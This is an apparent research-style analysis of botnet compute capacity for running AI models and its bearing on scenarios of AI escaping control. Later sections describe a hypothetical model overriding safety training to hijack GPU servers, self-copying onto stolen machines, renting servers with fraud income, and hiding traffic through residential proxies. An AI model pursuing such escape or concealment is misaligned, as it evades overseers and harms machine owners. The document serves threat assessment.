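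A card could also work on several requests at once, producing one token for each request every time it reads the weights. Each request needs memory for its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the card has about 4 gigabytes left for this. If three requests fit, the total rises to about 350,000 tokens per second.

The other 900,000 infected PCs could run the 4-billion-weight model. If 27% of them are online and the malware again runs 40% of the time, about 97,000 copies would be working at any moment, together generating about 230,000 tokens per second.

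Like the training estimate, these figures assume that a tenth of infected PCs have a good graphics card. If only 1% did, 2,700 cards would be online, and if all million machines were gaming PCs, there would be 270,000.

The operator would first have to send the 7.5 gigabytes of weights to each of 100,000 gaming PCs, a total of 750 terabytes. One PC could download its copy in just over three minutes at the average US speed of 310 Mbps, but a download that large is easier to notice than ordinary malware, which is thousands of times smaller.

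### What Petals showed about larger models

Larger models have to be split among several PCs. Petals, a volunteer system that researchers released in 2022, divides a model by layers, as SWARM does for training. A user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold the whole model. The main test model, BLOOM, has 176 billion weights, which take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. That would fill 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each, or 22 cards at 8 bits.

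The most realistic test used 14 machines in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, including two with RTX 3060s. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, report that BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second on this network. A single PC repeatedly loading the weights from its ordinary memory could produce at most 0.18 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast graphics card.

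Delay mattered much more than bandwidth. On three data-center chips, cutting the connection speed from 1,000 to 100 Mbps slowed BLOOM only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second, because each machine passes on a few kilobytes per token. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed it to 1.23. The same increase in delay slowed Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second.

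Petals can also recover when a machine goes offline. Each machine stores the KV cache for its own layers, so that part of the cache is lost when the machine disconnects. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine, which lets a replacement rebuild the missing part. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of BLOOM split into four parts. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, their method produced 7.76 tokens per second on a 1,024-token text, compared with 0.48 for starting again after each failure. When one in 100 failed, starting again didn't finish within an hour.

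Later systems are mostly designed to reduce the time that machines spend waiting. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps chains of machines short where possible, because each extra machine adds delay, and uses spare machines to run more copies of the model. In a test with a 32-billion-weight model on seven high-end gaming cards, it handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system. But the cards were in data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them, so this was an easier test than home connections would be.

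BloomBee, which extends Petals, is designed for slower links. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Petals ran on machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, sending data between them took 57% of the time. BloomBee compresses the data and divides requests into small groups, so that a card can work on one group while it sends another. With links limited to 20 Mbps, BloomBee ran a model with 30 billion weights on three RTX 5090 gaming cards at 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as fast as Petals. The cards were answering 32 requests at once, so each answer grew by only about two tokens per second.

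### A trillion weights in 61 homes

Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model that has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), it takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Each of its 61 layers is about 8 gigabytes, so an RTX 3060 with 12 gigabytes of memory can hold only one. Holding the whole model therefore takes a chain of 61 gaming PCs, with a combined 732 gigabytes of graphics memory.

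Chen and colleagues give a formula for the delay each time data passes from one machine to the next:

*delay per hop = travel time + (number of requests × data per request ÷ connection speed)*

For Kimi K2.6, each token's data is about 115 kilobits, which takes 2 milliseconds to upload at 57 Mbps. If the travel time between two homes in the same country is 30 milliseconds, then:

*61 hops × 32 milliseconds + 74 milliseconds to read the active weights ≈ 2 seconds per token*

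A 1,000-token answer would take 34 minutes. With travel times of 10 milliseconds, as in the Parallax test, it would take about 13 minutes. Most home PCs can't accept direct connections, so many hops would have to go through a relay, which could double the delay. Four machines in the Petals test were behind firewalls and needed relays.

Speculative decoding can save time by having a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If each pass checked eight predictions and accepted three on average, the chain would produce about one token per second. But the extra predictions use more bandwidth, so BloomBee switches the technique off when the links are too slow for it to help.

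If each PC stays on for about six and a half hours, a chain of 61 PCs would lose one about every six minutes, or about five during a 34-minute answer. With Petals' method, a spare PC that already had the right layer could take over after about 18 seconds, the time it would take to resend 9,000 tokens of earlier data at 57 Mbps.

The same chain can handle many requests at once, because each card is idle almost all the time. Upload speed then limits the output. Every PC has to pass on the data for the whole prompt as well as the answer, which takes 18 seconds for a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. One chain could therefore write at most 55 tokens per second across all its requests. The 10,800 gaming PCs working at any moment would form 177 chains, which together could write at most about 10,000 tokens per second.

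The forum post's prediction is therefore technically plausible. A model with 405 billion weights that uses all of them for each token would fit on about 21 of these PCs and produce a token every 1.7 seconds. But an operator would get far more work out of the same PCs by running a separate small model on each. A middle option is to split a model with 32 billion weights between two PCs, which could produce about seven tokens per second.

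### How capable the small models are

Epoch AI estimated, using data up to August 2025, that a single top gaming card can run models that match the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag still holds, the best models that can run on one card in December 2026 match frontier models released between December 2025 and June 2026. The estimate assumes an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, and few infected PCs would have that card.

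Epoch AI's data also includes models small enough for a 12-gigabyte graphics card. One of these, Qwen3 14B, was released in April 2025 and scored 45 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 43. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 14B scored 60%, almost twice the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch lists at 1.8 trillion weights.

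Benchmarks probably overstate small models' abilities. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared open and closed models of all sizes, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't tune for. If small models have a similar gap between public and private results, their true lag could be well over a year.

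Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the frontier by an average of just four months since January 2026. The estimate covers models like Kimi K2.6, which a botnet operator could run only on long, slow chains of PCs.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees, according to *Our latest work*. Models months behind the frontier would be even less dependable, especially on long tasks where one early mistake can ruin the rest.

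But small models can already do a lot of harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites a study in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Based on past cases and models with fewer than 30 billion weights, Puri also estimates that ten V100s, a data-center chip from 2017, would be enough to run any one of the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning or deepfake campaigns considered. Ten V100s cost thousands of dollars secondhand. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models this small could carry out every campaign. If they can, a criminal wouldn't need a botnet to run them. The 27,000 gaming cards have about 1,000 times the memory bandwidth of ten V100s.

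### Why TV boxes and cameras add almost nothing

Petals was designed for machines with a graphics card that has at least 8 gigabytes of memory, 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 100 Mbps connection. A cheap TV box has 1 or 2 gigabytes of memory in total. It could hold a model with a billion weights, but would take 44 minutes to process a prompt the length of a long article. In that time, a gaming PC running a model 15 times as large would finish about 50 such requests.

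NetNut's two million boxes could together generate about 670,000 tokens per second if they did nothing else, more than three times as many as the gaming PCs. But the model producing them would be good for little more than short, formulaic messages, and it could not solve a hard problem however many answers it generated.

Joining the boxes together doesn't help much either. Kimi K2.6 would need at least 600 of them, with each layer spread over several boxes. Even in a simple chain, passing data between boxes would alone take about 20 seconds per token.

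Cameras of the kind that Mirai infected have at most 256 megabytes of memory, and their own software uses some of it. A model with half a billion weights would not fit, because it needs about 250 megabytes even at 4 bits per weight. A model with 100 million weights would fit, but at the camera's estimated speed it would produce one token every 20 seconds.

### The botnet against a frontier company's chips

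Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 can generate about 400,000 tokens per second. The estimate is calibrated with real tests and uses the same mix of 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers as the botnet figures above. The next table compares this rack with a million infected PCs.

| What the botnet runs | Copies working at once | Tokens per second | Share of one rack's output |
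|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion weights, one gaming PC each | 10,800 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 4 billion weights, one office PC each | 97,000 | 230,000 | 58% |
| 1 trillion weights, 61 gaming PCs each | 177 | 10,000 | 2.5% |

Only the last row compares the botnet and the rack on the same model. In the other two rows, the botnet runs a far smaller and less capable model than the rack does.

The 10,800 gaming cards have nearly seven times the rack's memory bandwidth. The rack uses its bandwidth more efficiently because its 13.4 terabytes of memory are enough to serve hundreds of users each time it reads the weights. In Epoch AI's model of the rack, output rises with the number of users up to about 870. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that someone running a large model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times as much as a company that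 combines many users' requests.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its computing power to run models for users. That half was equivalent to about 4,800 of these racks, at about 180 H100-equivalents each. If OpenAI's older chips were as efficient as the new ones, which is a generous assumption, the company could generate about 1.9 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6. That is about 10,000 times what the botnet's gaming PCs could generate with a small model, and 200,000 times what they could generate with Kimi K2.6.

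Actual traffic gives a smaller ratio. Epoch AI reports that Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, a figure that very likely includes prompts as well as answers. With both included, the botnet's gaming PCs would process about 1.8 million tokens per second, or 1/670 of Google's total. Google probably uses small models for many of these requests too.

Botnets compare better with AI chips in memory bandwidth than in FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, with a range of 68 to 75 million. The 27,000 gaming cards online have 9,700 terabytes per second, or about 1/7,200 of that. In FLOP/s, the same cards have 1/29,000 of the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

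### What would shift the answer

Small models are improving quickly. Puri compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling 5- to 10-fold per year because of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition. If the required size kept falling tenfold a year, a model that fits on an RTX 3060 could match today's Kimi K2.6 by late 2028. The trend may slow before then, and the best models will also have improved.

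More memory in ordinary PCs would matter almost as much. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token, so it needs a lot of memory but little memory bandwidth. An office PC with 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory and no graphics card could run it at about 16 tokens per second. The July 2025 version scored 53, about level with OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, on the same index where Qwen3 14B scored 45. If most infected PCs had 32 gigabytes of memory, an operator could run a model like this on hundreds of thousands of machines instead of 27,000.

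Built-in AI processors would mainly speed up prefill, the step that makes office PCs so slow. The operator might also not need to send out any weights, because some Copilot+ PCs come with a small model installed. In *Import AI 432*, Clark describes prototype malware from the security company Dreadnode that used a small Microsoft model on the victim's own computer. With custom tools and some help from its developer, the malware found and exploited a badly configured Windows service. Clark points out that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

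If half the PCs in a botnet of one million were AI laptops, 135,000 of those laptops would be online at a time, five times the number of gaming PCs in the estimate. If each ran a model with 8 billion weights 40% of the time, together they could generate nearly 800,000 tokens per second, as many as two GB200 racks. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3.4-fold per year, so the growth of data centers would cancel out a fivefold gain in about 16 months.

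## What does the comparison mean for an AI that starts with stolen computers?

Some people worry that an AI could escape its developer's control with no hardware or money, only the ability to hack. It would copy itself onto other people's computers, use them to earn money or break into more computers, and keep growing until nobody could find and shut down every copy. In some versions of this argument, the first stolen computers are a botnet.

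### From home PCs to servers

In an online debate in 2012, one participant imagined an AI that developed as a character in video games and used the players' graphics cards to run millions of copies of itself. It earned billions from games and spent the money on chip factories and data centers. Another participant suggested that it could infect Windows PCs instead, as criminals do. The first replied that botnets provide very little computing power, and that running one would turn people against the AI from the start. A third pointed out that an AI with a bank account could do small online jobs and rent servers, so it wouldn't need a large botnet.

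The video game scenario assumed that a superhuman AI would fit on one gaming PC. The scenario's inventor later estimated that a human-level AI would need 10 to 100 of the best graphics cards of 2012, or about one card from 2020. Even that estimate looks too optimistic, because the models that fit on an RTX 3060, a card from 2021, are well behind the ones that recently failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

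Stolen machines play a smaller part in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky. Most of it concerns a world in which companies choose to run huge numbers of human-level AIs. Karnofsky assumes that training such an AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, so the computers that trained it could then provide:

*10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years of work*

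An appendix considers what would happen if people ran only a few human-level AIs. One of them could hack into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then recruit human helpers and earn money to pay for more servers. To outsiders, this might look like people renting computers for financial trading. The AI would only need to steal enough computing power for the first few copies. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, one H100 could in theory run ten. NetNut's two million TV boxes could run 860 at their theoretical peak, or about 100 after the usual losses, but only if each copy could be split among thousands of boxes without slowing down.

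A later scenario gives numbers for botnets as well as servers. A user tells a model to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Collecting information becomes a habit strong enough to override the model's safety training, and the model breaks into machines with GPUs to run more copies. With 2,600 copies, it could do 50 years of work in a week. Each copy needs 10^14 FLOP per token and runs at four tokens per second, roughly the speed of human thought, so for 2,500 copies the total is:

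*2,500 copies × 4 tokens per second × 10^14 FLOP per token = 10^18 FLOP/s*

The AI would need 10^18 FLOP/s, which equals 1,000 H100s. Systems engineers expected home computers to be about 1,000 times less efficient because each copy of the AI would be spread over many machines. This raises the requirement to 10^21 FLOP/s, or a million H100-equivalents. The most generous botnet in the scenario has ten million computers, 30% of them with AI processors that reach 30 TFLOP/s, and it falls short by a factor of 11. Smaller data centers look much more promising, since an AI that seized 30% of a cloud company's 3,500 H100s would have enough.

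The engineers also guessed that a model spread over home computers might take a second or more to produce each token. The earlier estimate for Kimi K2.6 on 61 gaming PCs was about two seconds per token.

### Slow links, richer rivals and better models

Critics in the 2012 debate argued that each machine added to a shared calculation brings more coordination work, which eventually slows the calculation more than the machine speeds it up. For training, the evidence since then supports them. Their opponents replied that the AI could be many separate minds that cooperate like employees of a company, who can work together even though speech carries only a few kilobits per second.

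Stolen computers could run many copies of an AI if each copy fits on one machine. A million infected PCs could keep about 10,800 copies of a 15-billion-weight model working at once, and those copies could exchange text easily. But the model would be small, and a task that is too hard for one copy may be too hard for all of them. As one critic noted, if people could communicate hundreds of thousands of times faster, their companies would not become more effective by the same factor.

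Another objection is that legitimate owners have far more computing power. Colossus 2 alone has 17,000 times NetNut's peak. The 2012 critics added that if botnets could take over whole industries, spammers would have done it already.

How much the gap in computing power matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI that wants to train a better successor is competing with companies that use 10^27 FLOP or more for one model, and no botnet would help much. An AI that only wants to keep running needs enough hardware for one copy. Aims such as phishing or disinformation fall in between. Puri estimated that ten old data-center chips would be enough for them, so an AI could send convincing emails even with 17,000 times less computing power than SpaceXAI.

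A more recent objection is that a rogue AI would have to compete for hardware with companies and governments, which can run larger models and pay for them legally. Someone who had OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2011, nine years before its release, could probably have become rich, but a business that relied on it today would quickly lose to rivals with newer models. An AI limited to a small model would have the same problem, which would make it harder to earn money for more servers.

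Models are coming to need less computing power to run, but this helps the AI only partly, because competitors' models improve too. It helps more against targets that don't improve, such as a TV box whose owner never updates it. An AI might also train smaller versions of itself to suit different victims' hardware, as in another scenario, though it would first need the computing power to train them.

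### One server or 185,000 TV boxes

The strongest reply is that, because botnets are weak, an AI looking for computing power would have little reason to collect millions of home devices when a single server can do the same work. The next table shows how many devices would match one server with eight H100s.

| Device | To match the server's peak FLOP/s | To match its memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
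| Gaming PC (RTX 3060) | 314 | 74 |
| Office PC, 2020 | 20,800 | 670 |
| TV box (X96Q) | 185,000 | 12,800 |

After accounting for losses, the server compares even better with the botnet than the table suggests. At 40% of its peak it delivers the equivalent of 3.2 H100s, while the middle estimate for all of NetNut is about 10, so three servers would do roughly as much useful work as the botnet. Each server could also do work that the botnet can't, because its 640 gigabytes of fast memory are enough to hold Kimi K2.6 without any home internet connections between the model's layers.

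How many places could an AI hide a copy of itself? One estimate comes from a forum discussion of a fictional AI company that owns 15% of the world's AI computing power and can run about a million copies of its model. Each copy then needs:

*15% ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.5 × 10^-7, or about one part in 7 million*

The rounded figure in the discussion was one ten-millionth. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the share is 5 to 7.5 H100s, less than one server. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes and need at least seven H100s to hold them, so the estimate is about right for the best open models.

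The estimate could be too low for larger models. A company that runs a million copies shares each set of weights in memory among many copies, while a stolen copy running alone needs room for the whole set. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion weights, would take up 900 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which would require 12 H100s, or two servers. Once the weights were loaded, those servers could run many copies.

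Fifty million H100-equivalents would fill about six million eight-chip servers. Someone in the forum discussion suggested that an AI could try only the least secure 0.1% of suitable machines in the hope of never being caught. If that meant 6,000 servers, they would have more than 500 times NetNut's peak computing power. But large companies keep many of their chips in closely monitored data centers, so even the least secure 0.1% might be hard to break into. A participant also objected that administrators would notice a program that used so much of their machines' computing power. Past thefts of computing power by criminals give some idea of how quickly administrators would notice.

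### Hijacked GPU servers

ShadowRay is a series of attacks on servers that run Ray, free software for dividing AI work among many machines. The attackers used the servers' processors and GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, among other things. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* dates the first attacks to March 2024.

Nobody has published a count of the GPUs taken. Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks, reports in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it first investigated. Underhill (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, gives the number as more than 230,000. Attackers could reach these servers, but Oligo confirmed only some as vulnerable or already hijacked. Many belonged to startups, research labs and AI projects in the cloud, but others were decoys that security researchers had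 set up.

Even so, the 200,000 servers wouldn't have to include many good machines to exceed the computing power of the largest botnet. If one in 2,300 had a single H100 and an attacker took all of those, the attacker would have 86 H100s, the same as NetNut's peak. Smominru's half a million machines gave its operators the equivalent of about 13 H100s.

The later campaign had also been active since at least September 2024, according to ThreatCluster's *ShadowRay 2.0 Campaign Targets Vulnerable Ray Clusters for Cryptomining*, and Underhill reports that Oligo's researchers first detected it about 14 months later, in early November 2025. They found it through the attackers' malware on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab closed the account on November 5. Five days later the attackers were back on another site, and they continued through several more takedowns, according to Hive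 Pro.

This is evidence that thieves can use some AI servers for months, though not necessarily the same ones throughout. It is weaker evidence that a large model could run on them unnoticed. A miner can use whatever capacity is free and stop when the owner needs it. A model like Kimi K2.6 would constantly fill most of the GPU memory on an eight-H100 server, so the owner's programs would start to fail.

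### What a botnet's addresses could buy

A botnet might still be useful to an AI that has no interest in its processors. ZeroAccess shows how large the difference can be. By Wyke's estimate, its click fraud brought in $90,000 to $200,000 a day. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an assumed price, then:

*$90,000 ÷ ($2 × 24 hours) ≈ 1,900 H100s*

The higher income would be enough to rent about 4,200 H100-equivalents. The botnet's own PCs probably had fewer than 47 online at once, without counting graphics cards. An operator with that income today could therefore rent at least 40 times as much computing power as the infected PCs contained, in servers with fast links.

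The income figure is more than a decade old, and advertisers may be better at spotting fake clicks now. Renting also leaves a trail of payments and accounts. Cold Takes suggests that human helpers could rent the servers, or that the AI could pose as an ordinary customer, but investigators could then look for the helpers or the fake customer.

An AI on a few stolen servers could also use the addresses of infected home devices, routing its traffic through them as a residential proxy does, to make the servers harder to trace. Two million TV boxes, though nearly useless for running the AI itself, would be excellent for this.

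### Could AI build a much larger botnet?

All these comparisons use botnets that people built. An AI that is better at hacking might infect far more machines, perhaps with a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), published by the research organization GovAI, estimates how much AI could increase the damage from worms that destroy or encrypt data. It leaves out worms that build botnets, but both kinds have to spread, so its evidence on how far worms can reach is still useful.

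According to Halstead and Righetti, the hardest part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take over a computer remotely without its user doing anything that works on more than 10 million systems. Individual hackers released many successful worms before 2005, when security was weaker. Since 2009 the only comparable ones that destroyed data have been WannaCry and NotPetya, which North Korea and Russia released in 2017 after somebody leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency.

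Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters took part in a second round that winter. Participants read a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' own estimates.

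Experts and superforecasters in the survey considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, or 3.5 times the chance without such an AI. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, a threefold increase. Expected damage from all such worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

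These numbers are shaky because Halstead and Righetti surveyed very few experts, chose people they could easily reach, and included some who had commented on earlier drafts. They also find the baseline damage estimates implausible, because the estimates are about ten times what past worms suggest. The roughly threefold increase in the chance of a major worm is more informative, since both groups arrived at it separately.

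The median forecasts of when AI would reach this level fell between 2029 and 2032, which already looks too late. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that produced working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti think a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, might meet their definition.

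The WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, doubling every 1.2 hours, before a researcher triggered a switch in its code that stopped most of the damage. About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that were vulnerable to it without a security update. At the same rate of doubling, it would have reached them all in another 13 hours.

Halstead and Righetti don't expect a real worm to get that far. A worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of new computers to infect, and the owners of the remaining machines start to disconnect and update them. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to three scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, in which a worm infects between 30 million and about 73 million computers. Those worms arrive by email, however, and a worm that needed no action from users might spread further.

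The next table converts these numbers into computing power under the same generous assumptions that 27% of the PCs are online at once and a tenth have an RTX 3060.

| PCs infected | PCs online at once | Peak H100-equivalents | Colossus 2 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 8 million | 23,000 | 63 |
| 73 million | 20 million | 57,000 | 26 |
| 400 million | 108 million | 313,000 | 4.7 |

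A worm on the scale of the Lloyd's scenarios could therefore build a botnet with 8 to 20 million PCs online at once, more than the upper estimate of 6 million for any botnet so far. It would still have only a small fraction of one data center's peak computing power. Even 400 million infected PCs would provide less than a third of the million H100-equivalents that the physics scenario requires. The true figures would probably be lower, because the Lloyd's worms mostly infect company computers, few of which have gaming cards. If only 1% of the 73 million PCs had one, the botnet would have about 12,500 H100-equivalents.

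The operator might not keep the stolen computers long. For widely used software, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of computers get a security update within two weeks to three months of its release. AI can also help software companies find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The authors expect attackers to benefit more than defenders in the first weeks or months after a more capable model appears, but are unsure who will benefit more after that.

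A very large botnet also attracts attention. Conficker infected about 10 million computers by Halstead and Righetti's count, but the criminals behind it never used it for a major attack, because it had spread so widely that security experts around the world were watching it. An AI trying to stay hidden would have the same problem with 73 million PCs, so a few badly secured servers would suit it better.
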